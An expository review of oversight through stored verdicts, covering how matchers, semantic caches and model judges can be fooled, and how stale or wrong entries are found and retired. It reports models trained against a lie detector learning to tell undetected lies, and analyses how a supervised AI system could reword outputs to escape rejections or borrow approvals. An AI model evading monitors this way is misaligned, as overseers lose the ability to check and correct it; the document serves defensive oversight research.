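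Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied whether models learn to escape a lie detector. They trained a detector to recognise lies from a model's internal activity and used it to help label pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2, because human raters may prefer a pleasing falsehood that they can't recognise as false. They then trained models on these labels. The trained model lied in 8 percent of its answers when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, and in 93 percent when the detector caught 57 percent.

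The second result is surprising because lying at random would have scored lower than telling the truth. If the detector catches 57 percent of lies, the average lie scores 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points. The model did better than this average by learning to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed.

The result depended on the training method. In these runs, the model tried several answers to each question and learned from their scores. When it learned only from fixed pairs of answers, it lied less than 25 percent of the time with realistic detectors. A strong penalty for departing from the original model also kept it honest. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave leave open whether the safeguards would work for much larger ones.

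### Why a low miss rate is not enough

Suppose that a matcher catches 98 percent of the rewordings of a rejected claim. If each rewording has a probability *p* of slipping through and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 50, the probability that the matcher misses at least one rewording is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. With 200 tries, it is 98 percent. To keep the probability below 5 percent over 50 tries, the matcher could miss no more than about one rewording in 1,000.

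The 64 percent figure is based on the assumptions that every claim is equally easy to disguise and that one failed try is no evidence about whether the next will succeed. The table shows what happens under other assumptions. The average chance of success per try is 2 percent in every row.

| Assumption | At least one success |
|---|---|
| 50 independent tries, same chance for every claim | 64% |
| 50 tries; a tenth of claims have an 11% chance per try, the rest 1% | 46% |
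| 50 tries in 10 groups, each of which succeeds or fails as a whole | 18% |
| 50 tries; 4% of claims have a 50% chance per try, the rest none | 4% |
| 5 independent tries, same chance for every claim | 10% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why differences between items matter so much. For a single item, doubling the number of tries squares the probability that they all fail, so failure soon becomes very unlikely. But if the chances of success for different items are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, doubling a large number of tries only halves the average failure rate, because the hardest items keep failing. Language models showed this pattern in repeated attempts at 128 mathematical problems. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that correlation between tries can also make the success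 rate rise slowly.

Even when the average across claims is low, the few claims that can be disguised may be almost certain to get through, as in the fourth row. The formula can also understate the risk, because a system that learns from each failure may improve its chances on later attempts.

Limiting the number of tries helps, as the last row shows, but a limit per claim requires the overseer to recognise when two outputs make the same claim. If the matcher could always do that, a system couldn't escape a verdict by rewording its output. A limit on all of a system's submissions avoids this problem but also restricts honest revisions. Neither limit helps much if the matcher is used to assign rewards during training, when a model may produce many thousands of outputs.

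### What fact-checking research has measured

Most experiments on deliberate rewording have tested programs that compare a claim with evidence, not with stored verdicts. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to verdict reuse, though both tasks require finding a relevant text and judging how it relates to the claim.

Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, surveyed 53 attacks in three classes:

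- Thirty-eight attacks change a claim or invent a new one. These are the closest to escape and borrowing. In one case, rewriting claims in a conversational style cut the recall of a document search from 90 to 72.2 percent.
- Thirteen attacks alter the evidence or add to it, which resembles poisoning. In one study, accuracy fell further as the researchers added more fabricated evidence.
- The other two create new pairs of claims and evidence to expose programs that guess from a claim's phrasing. For example, a program may have learned that claims containing "did not" are usually false. On one such set, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to below 60 percent.

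Liu and colleagues found published defences against only 13 of the 53 attacks, and against only two of the 13 on evidence.

*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tested how accurately language models judge claims after small changes to the claims' words and characters. The claims came from FEVER, a large collection with evidence from Wikipedia, and the evidence was left unchanged. The models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

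| Model | Original claims | Synonyms | Shuffled words | Heaviest character changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 94.0 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 48.7 |
| Mistral 7B, with examples | 83.8 | 81.2 | 59.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 7B, without examples | 77.4 | 74.3 | 65.0 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, without examples | 57.4 | 46.8 | 35.7 | 37.5 |

BERT, an older and much smaller model, was the most accurate on the original claims but lost 13 points when the researchers replaced adjectives with synonyms, while Mistral and Gemma lost about three. Some of the drop in accuracy from shuffling words may be justified, since a different word order can change what a claim means or leave it with no clear meaning.

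These figures probably overstate the weakness of current models, which are far larger. But they may understate how badly a deliberate search for effective changes could mislead the models tested, because Mamta and Cocarascu made their changes at random and note that many may have hit words that didn't matter to the verdict.

### When a rewrite becomes a different claim

The usual measure of these attacks is the share of rewrites that change a verifier's verdict. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can be badly inflated. In one example, a model rewrote the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. The rewrite gave the correct year, 2007, and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. The verifier no longer rejected the claim, so the usual measure counted a successful attack, even though the original falsehood was gone.

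Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways. Their method, AtomEval, splits the original claim into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and qualifiers such as dates and quantities. A rewrite counts as a success only if it changes the verdict and still implies every original statement. When a rewrite meets the second condition, a verdict of false on the original claim carries over to it.

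They tested the rewrites on two verifiers, one based on Gemma 7B and the other on BERT, using only claims that that verifier had originally judged correctly. The table shows some of the results as percentages of those claims. The fourth column counts only rewrites whose embedding similarity to the original is at least 0.65.

| Type of rewrite and model | Verifier | Changed the verdict | And was similar | And kept the claim |
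|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details removed, Mistral | Gemma | 78.4 | 32.0 | 0.3 |
| Details removed, GPT-4.1 | Gemma | 41.1 | 40.3 | 2.1 |
| More complex sentence, Mistral | BERT | 90.0 | 60.7 | 15.1 |
| More complex sentence, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.1 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| More complex sentence, GPT-4.1 | Gemma | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

In the first row, 294 of 375 rewrites changed the verdict, but only one of them kept the original claim. GPT-4.1's complex sentences, however, did defeat the BERT verifier about half of the time.

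When AtomEval was checked against human labels on 400 rewrites, about a fifth of those it accepted had changed the claim, so the last column may still be somewhat too high. Cen and colleagues also took 40 rewrites that had changed the verdict but no longer made the original claim, and asked GPT-4.1 to restore the claim with as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed AtomEval's check, but only nine still changed the verifier's verdict.

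An old verdict doesn't apply to a rewrite that makes a different claim, so the rewrite hasn't escaped it. If an assistant responds to a rejection by correcting the year, oversight has worked. If it instead removes the details that made the claim false, the weaker claim needs its own check. An overseer who counts these cases as escapes will think the matcher is worse than it is. Loosening the cut-off to catch them would wrongly apply old rejections to claims that may be true.

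An attempt to borrow a verdict, by contrast, succeeds only if the claim has changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it, but the matcher still accepts it. In the second row of the table, nearly all of GPT-4.1's successful rewrites stayed similar to the original, yet only about one in 20 kept the claim. A matcher that relied on the same similarity cut-off would have treated almost all of them as the same claim.

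### Borrowing and poisoning in semantic caches

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, measured the risk in semantic caches that several users share. They planted entries worded to match other users' harmless questions despite having unrelated meanings. In their main tests, about 86 percent of the harmless questions retrieved a planted answer. Without the special wording, none did. On caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the rate was 78 to 88 percent.

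They trace the weakness to the purpose of a semantic cache, which needs embeddings that map similar inputs to similar vectors. Security systems often use functions that turn similar inputs into very different outputs, which makes it hard to construct a false match.

They also derive a minimum rate of false matches. If a stored answer matches a share *h* of all queries but is right for only a share *q*, then at least

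1 − q/h

of its matches are wrong. An approval that matches 3 percent of outputs but settles only 2 percent is wrong for at least a third of its matches. If the overseer loosens the cut-off until it matches 4 percent, the minimum rises to half.

A verdict store is safer than these caches if only careful judges can add entries. It loses some of that protection if it automatically saves reworded claims that match existing entries, because a claim that wrongly matches an approved one is then stored as approved itself. Even a correct verdict can do harm if its wording matches claims it doesn't settle, so whoever adds an entry should check what else it matches.

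### Defences and what they cost

Before the search, software can standardize unusual characters and capitals and correct many spelling mistakes with little computation. Magomere and colleagues found that rewriting claims in a standard form also helps with natural edits, but this can change a claim's strength, and a deliberate rewording could exploit that.

Another option is to train the matcher on altered claims, but the results are mixed. In Mamta and Cocarascu's tests, this training raised BERT's accuracy on the heaviest character changes from 48.7 to 77.1 percent but didn't help with swapped letters. When they instead put altered examples in Mistral's instructions, most kinds of change hurt its performance more than before. Zhao and colleagues had more success when they added 20,000 empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a model judge's training data. On one set of questions, the judge then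 approved a typical empty phrase 2.0 percent of the time, down from 10.9 percent, even though that phrase was not in the new data.

Wording that fools one matcher may not fool another. Zhang and colleagues' planted entries worked about 93 percent of the time on the embedding model they were designed for, about 80 percent on a closely related model, and 50 to 60 percent on less similar ones. Requiring two dissimilar matchers to agree would stop many of these false matches, but far from all.

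To prevent an AI system from borrowing an approval, the overseer should reuse the approval only if all the matchers accept the match. To prevent the system from escaping a rejection, the overseer should stop the output for a closer look if even one matcher matches it to a rejected claim. Both rules lead to more fresh judgments.

The benefit also depends on how often the matchers fail together. If two matchers each miss 2 percent of rewordings independently, both miss only 0.04 percent, and at least one of 50 tries succeeds about 2 percent of the time. But if the second matcher misses 55 percent of the rewordings that get past the first, that figure rises to about 42 percent. Asking the same model several times is even less useful, and Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting did not reliably protect their judges. Using a language model as the second matcher also adds its own weaknesses.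 *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) found significant vulnerabilities in model judges across 45 studies.

If the supervised model can't see the store's entries, the similarity scores or the cut-off, it has less information to use in rewording its output to change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested one form of secrecy on a cache of answers, adding a secret string to every text before computing its embedding. This lowered the success rate of planted entries by only 10 to 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache prevented one user's entries from reaching another, but left fewer answers to reuse. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest developers to learn why an output failed or to dispute a bad match.

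Hiding the store does not help if the matcher's decisions shape the training rewards. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model learned to evade a detector that it never saw and that only influenced the labels. They recommend a separate monitor that plays no part in training. For a verdict store, that would mean keeping at least one matcher out of training.

**Judging some matched cases afresh.** If the overseer sends a random 5 percent of matched outputs to a careful judge, a system that borrows 50 verdicts has a 92 percent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.95^50). Each further attempt raises that chance. The system must not be able to predict which cases will be checked, and when the judge finds a bad match, the overseer has to recheck other outputs that used the same entry. These checks can't reveal escapes, because escaped outputs aren't among the matches.

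If a careful judge fully checks every output that doesn't match a previously judged one, a system that rewords its output to escape a verdict only gets a fresh judgment, which should usually be the same. This is the strongest defence against escape, but a system that rewords all its outputs could force the overseer to run a full check every time.

Fresh judgments can also be wrong. If a judge wrongly approves a false claim 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, an AI system that rewords a rejected claim to get 50 fresh judgments has a 92 percent chance of at least one approval. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge tends to make the same mistake about the same claim, but any wrong approval would then enter the store. Before saving an approval, the overseer can search again for earlier rejections, using a looser cut-off, and have a judge resolve any conflict.

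## What happens when a stored verdict is out of date or was wrong from the start?

Even when every match is correct and nobody is trying to evade the store, a reused verdict can be wrong because the entry itself is wrong. There are four ways this can happen:

| Cause | Factual claim | AI output |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | "The agency offers free flu vaccines to everyone over 65" was true until the agency raised the age to 70 | A program worked until a library it uses renamed a function |
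| New evidence arrived | A judge rejected the vitamin D claim, and then a large trial supported it | A judge approved a program as safe, and then someone found a flaw in a library it uses |
| The standard changed | The agency used to accept "clinically proven" after one good trial and now requires two | A chatbot's advice on doses was acceptable until a new policy required it to refer users to a pharmacist |
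| The judge erred | A judge misread a table in a trial report | A judge approved a summary without noticing that it left out a side effect |

The last row describes verdicts that were wrong from the start. The other rows describe stale verdicts, which were right by the evidence and standards in use when they were made.

How much past work an overseer has to recheck and fix depends on why the stored verdict is wrong. If the agency raised the vaccination age in March, leaflets approved in February were correct when they came out. The flaw in the library, however, was there before anyone found it, so every program that passed because of the old verdict may be unsafe, including those already in use. A judge's mistake also affects every past use of the verdict. When a standard changes, the overseer has to decide whether the new rule applies to old outputs. To find the affected outputs, the overseer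 needs a log of which entry decided each one.

### One mistake, applied many times

Suppose that judges are wrong 5 percent of the time and that 1,000 outputs make the same claim. If judges checked each output independently, they would make about 50 mistakes, and their disagreements would alert the overseer to a problem. If the overseer reused a single verdict for all 1,000, the expected number of mistakes would still be 50, but there would be a 95 percent chance of none and a 5 percent chance of 1,000. Even if the verdict were wrong, the log would show 1,000 consistent decisions, which would look like strong support for it.

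The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) documents a mistake of this kind. The Board reviews content decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the cartoon because it matched an image in one of its Media Matching Service banks.

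These banks store verdicts on images and videos. Human reviewers choose an item, and software converts it into a string of data called a hash. Depending on the bank's settings, Meta may delete matching posts, put a warning on them or leave them alone. A bank can scan posts already on the platform as well as new uploads, so a wrong entry can affect old posts too.

A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before adding an item to this type of bank, so the safeguard evidently failed. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but cited its policy on violence and incitement instead. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

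Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals, but the image stayed in the bank. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post, yet Meta had still not reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then reversed all the remaining removals, including the five upheld on appeal, and the penalties that came with them. It told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

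The appeals produced 210 new verdicts that contradicted the stored verdict, but each corrected the decision on only one post. A store of verdicts on AI outputs would have the same weakness if a judge could overrule a match without triggering a review of the stored verdict.

Such a review would not need many appeals. Suppose that 5 percent of appeals against correct entries succeed by mistake. The chance that an entry's first three appeals all succeed is then 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. An overseer that paused entries on this basis would needlessly pause only about five in a store of 40,000 correct entries. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes a similar "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams already used. It pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones is high enough. Reviewers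 can also move harmless items to an "ignore" bank to prevent further removals. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that later steps in moderation may correct a bank's mistakes and that the figures could mislead.

Appeals are less useful for finding wrong approvals. A user whose post is removed has a reason to appeal, but a developer whose AI system gets a false claim approved does not, and readers may not realise the claim is false. An overseer has to find these mistakes through random audits.

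### Errors that outlive the original entry

Deleting a wrong entry is not enough if it has already influenced other entries. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this problem in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, which concerns AI agents that learn from stored experience. A faulty rule leads an agent to act badly, and the agent saves a record of what it did. When it later derives new rules from its records, it may derive the same faulty rule again. Deleting the first rule leaves the records and the second rule in place.

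The researchers tested several kinds of memory on household, shopping and science tasks, with three language models. Agents that stored both records and rules did worse than agents that stored only records in seven of nine comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout, agents that stored both completed 7.2 percent of the science tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for agents that stored only records and 9.4 percent for an agent with no memory. But storing both was better for Gemma 4 on two of the three kinds of task. The extra rules could have hurt performance in other ways, so these results do not show that faulty rules were producing more faulty rules. The researchers also found links between earlier and later rules, which they describe only as consistent with that explanation.

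A verdict store can have the same problem if judges read old verdicts as precedents and the overseer saves the judges' new decisions. If a mistaken vitamin D verdict persuades a judge to reject a true claim about zinc, correcting the vitamin D entry leaves the zinc entry wrong. The overseer can trace such errors only if each entry lists the precedents its judge saw.

Checking verdicts more carefully before storing them helps, but it is unlikely to keep out every mistake. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that wrong records are often unavoidable even when people inspect an agent's work. In its tests, a driving agent that stored some wrong records immediately fell behind a version that stored only correct ones.

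### Why a good track record can hide a stale entry

*Many Steps into One* shows that scoring entries by audit can work badly as a way to find bad ones when facts change. Under this method, an entry gains a point when an audit confirms it and loses one when an audit contradicts it. Five small language models answered questions that required several steps through a database, and the system stored shortcuts for answering similar questions later. During each run of 200,000 questions, the researchers changed facts in the database 24 times and checked a random tenth of the answers.

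They counted an answer as stale if it was wrong but had been right when the system stored the shortcut. For a semantic cache, a hit was stale if the cached answer was wrong for the new question but would have been right when the system saved it. These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Stale answers per 10,000 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 37.9% |
| Keep every shortcut | 1,290 | 53.4% |
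| Delete a shortcut when its score reaches zero | 967 | 61.3% |
| Statistical test, no notice of changes | 70 | 65.0% |
| Statistical test, notice of every change | 0 | 64.8% |
| Semantic cache modelled on vCache | 30 | 37.7% |

The semantic cache answered about 1,240 of every 10,000 questions from memory, and roughly 770 of those answers were wrong. Only about 4 percent of the errors came from facts that had changed. Nearly all the other answers were wrong from the start, because the cache had stored the model's unchecked answers and its error limit covered only disagreement with that model. An overseer who fills a verdict store with a weak judge's decisions would therefore gain little from watching for outdated verdicts.

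A score that adds one point for each passed audit and subtracts one for each failure reacts slowly, because new failures must first cancel out old successes. If an entry has passed 500 audits, it needs about 500 failures to return to its starting score. If audits cover 5 percent of uses, that could take 10,000 wrong decisions. An entry that becomes only partly wrong may never reach zero. If its failure rate rises from 5 to 25 percent, it still gains three points for every one it loses.

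*Many Steps into One* recommends giving failures more weight. If a healthy entry fails with probability q₀ and a stale one with probability q₁, one failure should count as much as

ln(q₁/q₀) / ln[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

successes. For 5 and 25 percent, this is 1.61/0.24, or about 7. The overseer keeps a warning score that rises by 7 after each failure and falls by 1 after each success, but never below zero, so an entry can't build up credit. When the score reaches a set limit, the overseer retires the entry. In the researchers' calculations, this detected the change after 41 checked uses, 5.7 times faster than equal weights with the same rate of false alarms. In a comparison on the same 156 stale shortcuts, simple scores left about half in service at the end of the run, while a test that set the weights separately for each shortcut left 2 percent.

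These experiments had an exact way to check answers. If a careful judge has to do the checking instead, a wrong verdict on a claim that comes up only a few times a year could remain in use for years before audits revealed the error.

### Expiry dates, recheck schedules and change notices

Entries that nobody uses often enough to audit can have an expiry date. The right interval depends on how quickly verdicts go out of date. In one test, *Many Steps into One* used real changes to facts in Wikidata, a public database, between 1992 and 2016. Typically, about 3.3 percent of the answers in a group of similar questions changed in a year. If a share *v* of verdicts goes stale each year and the overseer rechecks each entry every *T* years, the average share that is stale at any time is approximately

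v × T / 2

when v × T is small. At 3.3 percent a year, annual rechecks would keep this share to about 1.7 percent and five-yearly rechecks to about 8 percent. For a store of 40,000 entries and a cost of $5 per judgment, annual rechecks would cost $200,000 a year and five-yearly ones $40,000. Using one interval for everything would waste money, because a verdict on who runs the health agency ages faster than one on when it was founded.

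The overseer should also recheck heavily used entries first. If an entry has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and each wrong use does $1 of harm, a $5 recheck that would catch the mistake is worthwhile once the overseer expects more than 100 further uses. This applies even to claims whose truth never changes, since the original judge may have been wrong.

Expiry dates are unnecessary for changes that someone announces, such as a new policy or a security warning about a library. The overseer can look up the affected entries immediately. But announcements are rarely complete, and in *Many Steps into One* even a few missed ones mattered:

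| Share of changes announced | Stale answers per 10,000, using notices alone | With the statistical test as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

In the Wikidata test, dropping an entry after every notice lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with leaving entries in use until the test retired them, because most of the answers from those entries were still right. For a verdict store, it is better to treat a notice as a reason to recheck an entry than as proof that the entry is wrong.

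### Recording what a verdict depends on

A notice is useful only if the overseer can tell which verdicts it affects. Suppose a medical journal retracts a trial of vitamin D. The verdict on the flu claim may depend on that trial, and an approved leaflet may depend on the verdict. A text search for "vitamin D" could miss some affected entries and return many others unrelated to the trial.

Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. In a *truth maintenance system*, each conclusion has a recorded justification, and the system withdraws the conclusion if that justification fails and no other supports it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to the memories of AI agents. Their system works as follows:

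1. A language model compares new evidence with the stored entries and marks those that it directly replaces as "superseded".
2. The system follows the recorded links from those entries. It marks claims that they supported as "needs verification".
3. It marks past decisions that used those claims as "historical only".
4. Everything else stays active, however similar its wording is.

Active entries rank higher unless a new question is about the past. In a test with 300 questions, PACMI answered 99 percent correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best alternative. But the researchers supplied the links by hand, and all 100 test cases had the same simple chain of dependencies. When the links were not followed, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old entries, so the model could usually see the new evidence even without following the links.

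In a larger store, following links can flag far more entries than are stale. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports a test in which 997 entries were downstream of a change but only about 275 were stale. An overseer who rechecked all 997 would make nearly four checks for each stale entry found. Following the recorded links also missed 34 stale entries with one of the two models tested, and none with the other.

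Without recorded links, someone has to notice that a new fact undermines an old entry. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether language models can do this. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark made an earlier one out of date without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 percent of the questions right overall, but its score depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

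| Type of question | The same fact changed | Another fact changed, with consequences for this one |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old information still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old information for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Asks for help that depends on the current situation | 71% | 55% |

The scenarios were about people's daily lives, and newer models may do better, but the pattern suggests that an overseer should explicitly ask the judge whether each retrieved verdict still holds. An AI output often relies on an assumption, and a model judge may accept that assumption even when it would spot the problem if asked directly.

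It may help even more to look for outdated entries as soon as new information arrives. When new information came in, one memory system in the study retrieved the old entry among its top three results in 60.5 percent of cases, but marked only 3.3 percent of those entries for an update. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides at this point whether to keep, replace or retire each related entry. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0 percent with the prototype and 8.7 percent without it.

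### How lawyers check whether a case still stands

Courts rely on precedents that later courts may overrule, so lawyers use *citators*, services that track how later decisions have treated a case. Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite employ legal editors to read new decisions and put coloured flags on the cases they affect. The labels are more detailed than "valid" and "invalid", because a later court may overrule a case, criticise its reasoning, or "distinguish" it by finding that it does not apply to a new set of facts.

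These distinctions would be useful in a verdict store. If a judge finds that the vitamin D verdict does not apply to people with a severe deficiency, the verdict is not wrong, but the overseer should record the limit so that the same false match doesn't recur.

Even professional citators make mistakes. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, cite comparisons from 2000 and 2018 in which the main services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. They tested whether language models could do the labelling, using 239 examples from the 2018 comparison. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79.1 percent of the time. It found 70 percent of the treatments that invalidated a case, and it was correct 84 percent of the time when it labelled a treatment as invalidating. Both figures are rough because the data included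 only 30 such treatments. The task was easier than a citator's daily work, because the researchers gave the models only the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that had explicitly overruled earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the overruled case or cases 73 percent of the time. GPT-5 did best when asked whether a decision had overruled a named earlier case, scoring 75 percent, but it wrongly said no in 55 of 236 cases. When GPT-5 had to identify the overruled cases itself, it scored 82 percent on decisions from 1954 onwards and 35 percent on those from before 1882. These models date from mid-2025, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. The results still suggest that an overseer should have judges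 record when they overrule an entry instead of relying on a model to work it out later from their written reasons.

### Deleting entries or marking them

Another option is to remove old entries. Researchers in *case-based reasoning*, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting stored solutions, have long treated forgetting as a normal part of memory. In *Levels of AI Memory*, Floyd, Leake and colleagues (2025) note that forgetting can help when information is no longer relevant, but may also discard something valuable. They suggest marking cases that someone has vetted and telling users whether an answer comes from an existing solution or is new. They also recommend keeping failures, because a record of them can help prevent repeats.

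Marking a stored verdict as retired is usually better than deleting it. An auditor may need to know why an output passed last year, and the old reasoning can speed up a recheck. In Wang and colleagues' tests of PACMI, a system that rewrote old entries in place answered 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100 percent for PACMI. A retired entry should not decide new cases, but the search can still show it to a judge. If the overseer deletes an expired rejection, an AI system can submit the same false claim again with no sign that it was rejected before. Deletion makes more sense for duplicates and for entries that nobody should have added.

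A store often holds copies of fact-checkers' verdicts. When a fact-checker corrects an article, the copy stays wrong until someone imports the corrected version. An overseer should therefore keep a link to the original and check it for changes. The number of published corrections does not reliably show how many verdicts are wrong, because errors stay uncorrected in articles that nobody re-examines.

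### When new verdicts stop arriving

A store also goes out of date if the people who supply it stop working or stop publishing in a form that others can use. *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues* mentions that Meta has removed fact-checking labels from some Facebook and Instagram content. Researchers use these labels to collect pairs of posts and matching fact-checks, as they did for MultiClaim. With fewer labels, it becomes harder to collect recent examples for training and testing a matcher.

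When a store stops receiving new verdicts, it has no match for new rumours. Its existing verdicts still match old claims, but nobody updates them. If 3.3 percent go stale each year, almost 10 percent will be out of date after three years. Searches will still work and may return the same entries with the same similarity scores, so measuring matching accuracy would not reveal the problem. The overseer would get an earlier warning by tracking the age of reused verdicts and the share of new claims without a match.

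## Do judges decide better when they are shown earlier decisions?

If an overseer finds an earlier case that resembles a new one but is unsure whether its verdict applies, they can show the earlier case to a judge as a precedent instead of copying the verdict. The judge still has to decide the new case, and reading the earlier one takes extra time, so showing precedents is worthwhile only if it makes decisions more accurate or more consistent.

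### Precedents that bind the judge

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions are a better guide than written rules. Judges either decided whether to keep or remove Reddit comments, or rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The 95 participants came from three Reddit communities and two groups of online workers. One group of workers had seen toxic posts, and the other had also been targeted by them.

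Some participants worked from written guidelines. The others used past cases, in three steps:

1. A search by embeddings retrieves the 15 most similar past cases from the same group.
2. The judge marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. A program adopts the most common decision among the precedents. If there is a tie, the nearest case settles it.

GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, also did the task both ways. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, or the group's average rating rounded to a whole number. The table shows the gain over written rules in percentage points. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

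| Group | People, bound by precedents | People, deciding freely after reading them | GPT-4 Turbo, bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | Unclear | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | Unclear | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (unclear) | +20.0 | +10.6 (unclear) |
| Had seen toxic posts | +16.7 | Unclear | +23.6 |
| Had also been targeted | +19.1 | Unclear | +20.8 |

The middle column comes from the same people as the column before it. After marking the precedents, they also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow the cases they had marked. In four of the five groups, only the binding version clearly beat the written rules.

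The likely reason is that the binding version ignores the judge's own opinion of the comment. Suppose a comment advertises a chat server for a game. A participant may find it harmless and want to keep it, but still recognise that it resembles six other advertisements. If the moderators removed all six, the program removes this one too. The participant judges only whether the comments are similar, so the outcome follows the moderators' standard. When participants decide freely, their own standards also influence the decision.

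So the gains in these four groups show that people are good at picking which old verdicts to apply, not that they judge better after reading precedents. Picking verdicts is closer to claim matching, with a person doing the matching. The binding rule also works only as well as the decisions it draws on. Here the stored decisions came from the same moderators whose decisions defined the right answer, so following them was bound to help if the cases were similar enough.

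The r/AmItheAsshole community, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, showed the opposite pattern. Free decisions improved by 20 points, while binding ones barely improved. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate a lot, even in ambiguous cases, which may leave less for precedents to clarify. That could explain why binding decisions barely improved, but not why free ones improved so much.

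These results come from few cases. People judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch. Chen and Zhang compared each version with the written rules but did not report directly comparing binding with free decisions, so the advantage of binding is less certain than it appears in the table. They never tested free decisions by the model because its context window could not hold all the precedents at once, and it judged each precedent separately instead.

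A judge that already favours one outcome can also get around the binding rule by marking only the cases that ended that way as precedents. This is possible because the model saw the old decision while judging whether the case was relevant, and the instructions defined a precedent as a case that supports a similar decision. Hiding the old decisions until the judge has chosen the precedents would prevent this, but Chen and Zhang did not try it.

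Retrieving more cases did not always improve accuracy. When the researchers simulated shorter lists, accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one toxicity group and five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Lists of one or three cases gave erratic results.

### Does the judge follow the decision or the facts?

When a model reads precedents and then decides freely, it can respond to the recorded decision, the facts of the old case, or both. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the decision and the facts one at a time to separate their effects.

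They paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds, warranties and insurance claims, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in 25% to 75% of its attempts. For each of these close calls, they wrote six versions with a few details changed, three that should be approved under the policy and three that should be denied.

In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. One near-copy that deserved denial involves only a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, and one that deserved approval involves a flat with no running water. DeepSeek approved the original request in three of six attempts without precedents. When it also saw the three near-copies that deserved denial, it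 approved the original in none of six attempts if their recorded decision was "deny" and in all six if it was "approve".

Yao and colleagues calculated two numbers from such comparisons. The *label effect* is the change in the approval rate when the same three precedents are labeled "approve" instead of "deny". The *facts contrast* is the change when three cases that deserve approval replace three that deserve denial, with no decisions shown. Without precedents, DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests was 51.5%.

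| Precedents shown | Labelled "approve" | No label | Labelled "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that deserve approval | 40.0 | 34.6 | 6.4 |
| Three that deserve denial | 76.7 | 58.5 | 32.1 |

The label effect is the average of the two differences between the "approve" and "deny" columns:

[(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] / 2 = 39.1 points

The facts contrast, which is the difference within the "no label" column, is about −24 points. The negative sign is surprising, since cases that deserved approval made the model less willing to approve. In the Airbnb example, having only ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no water.

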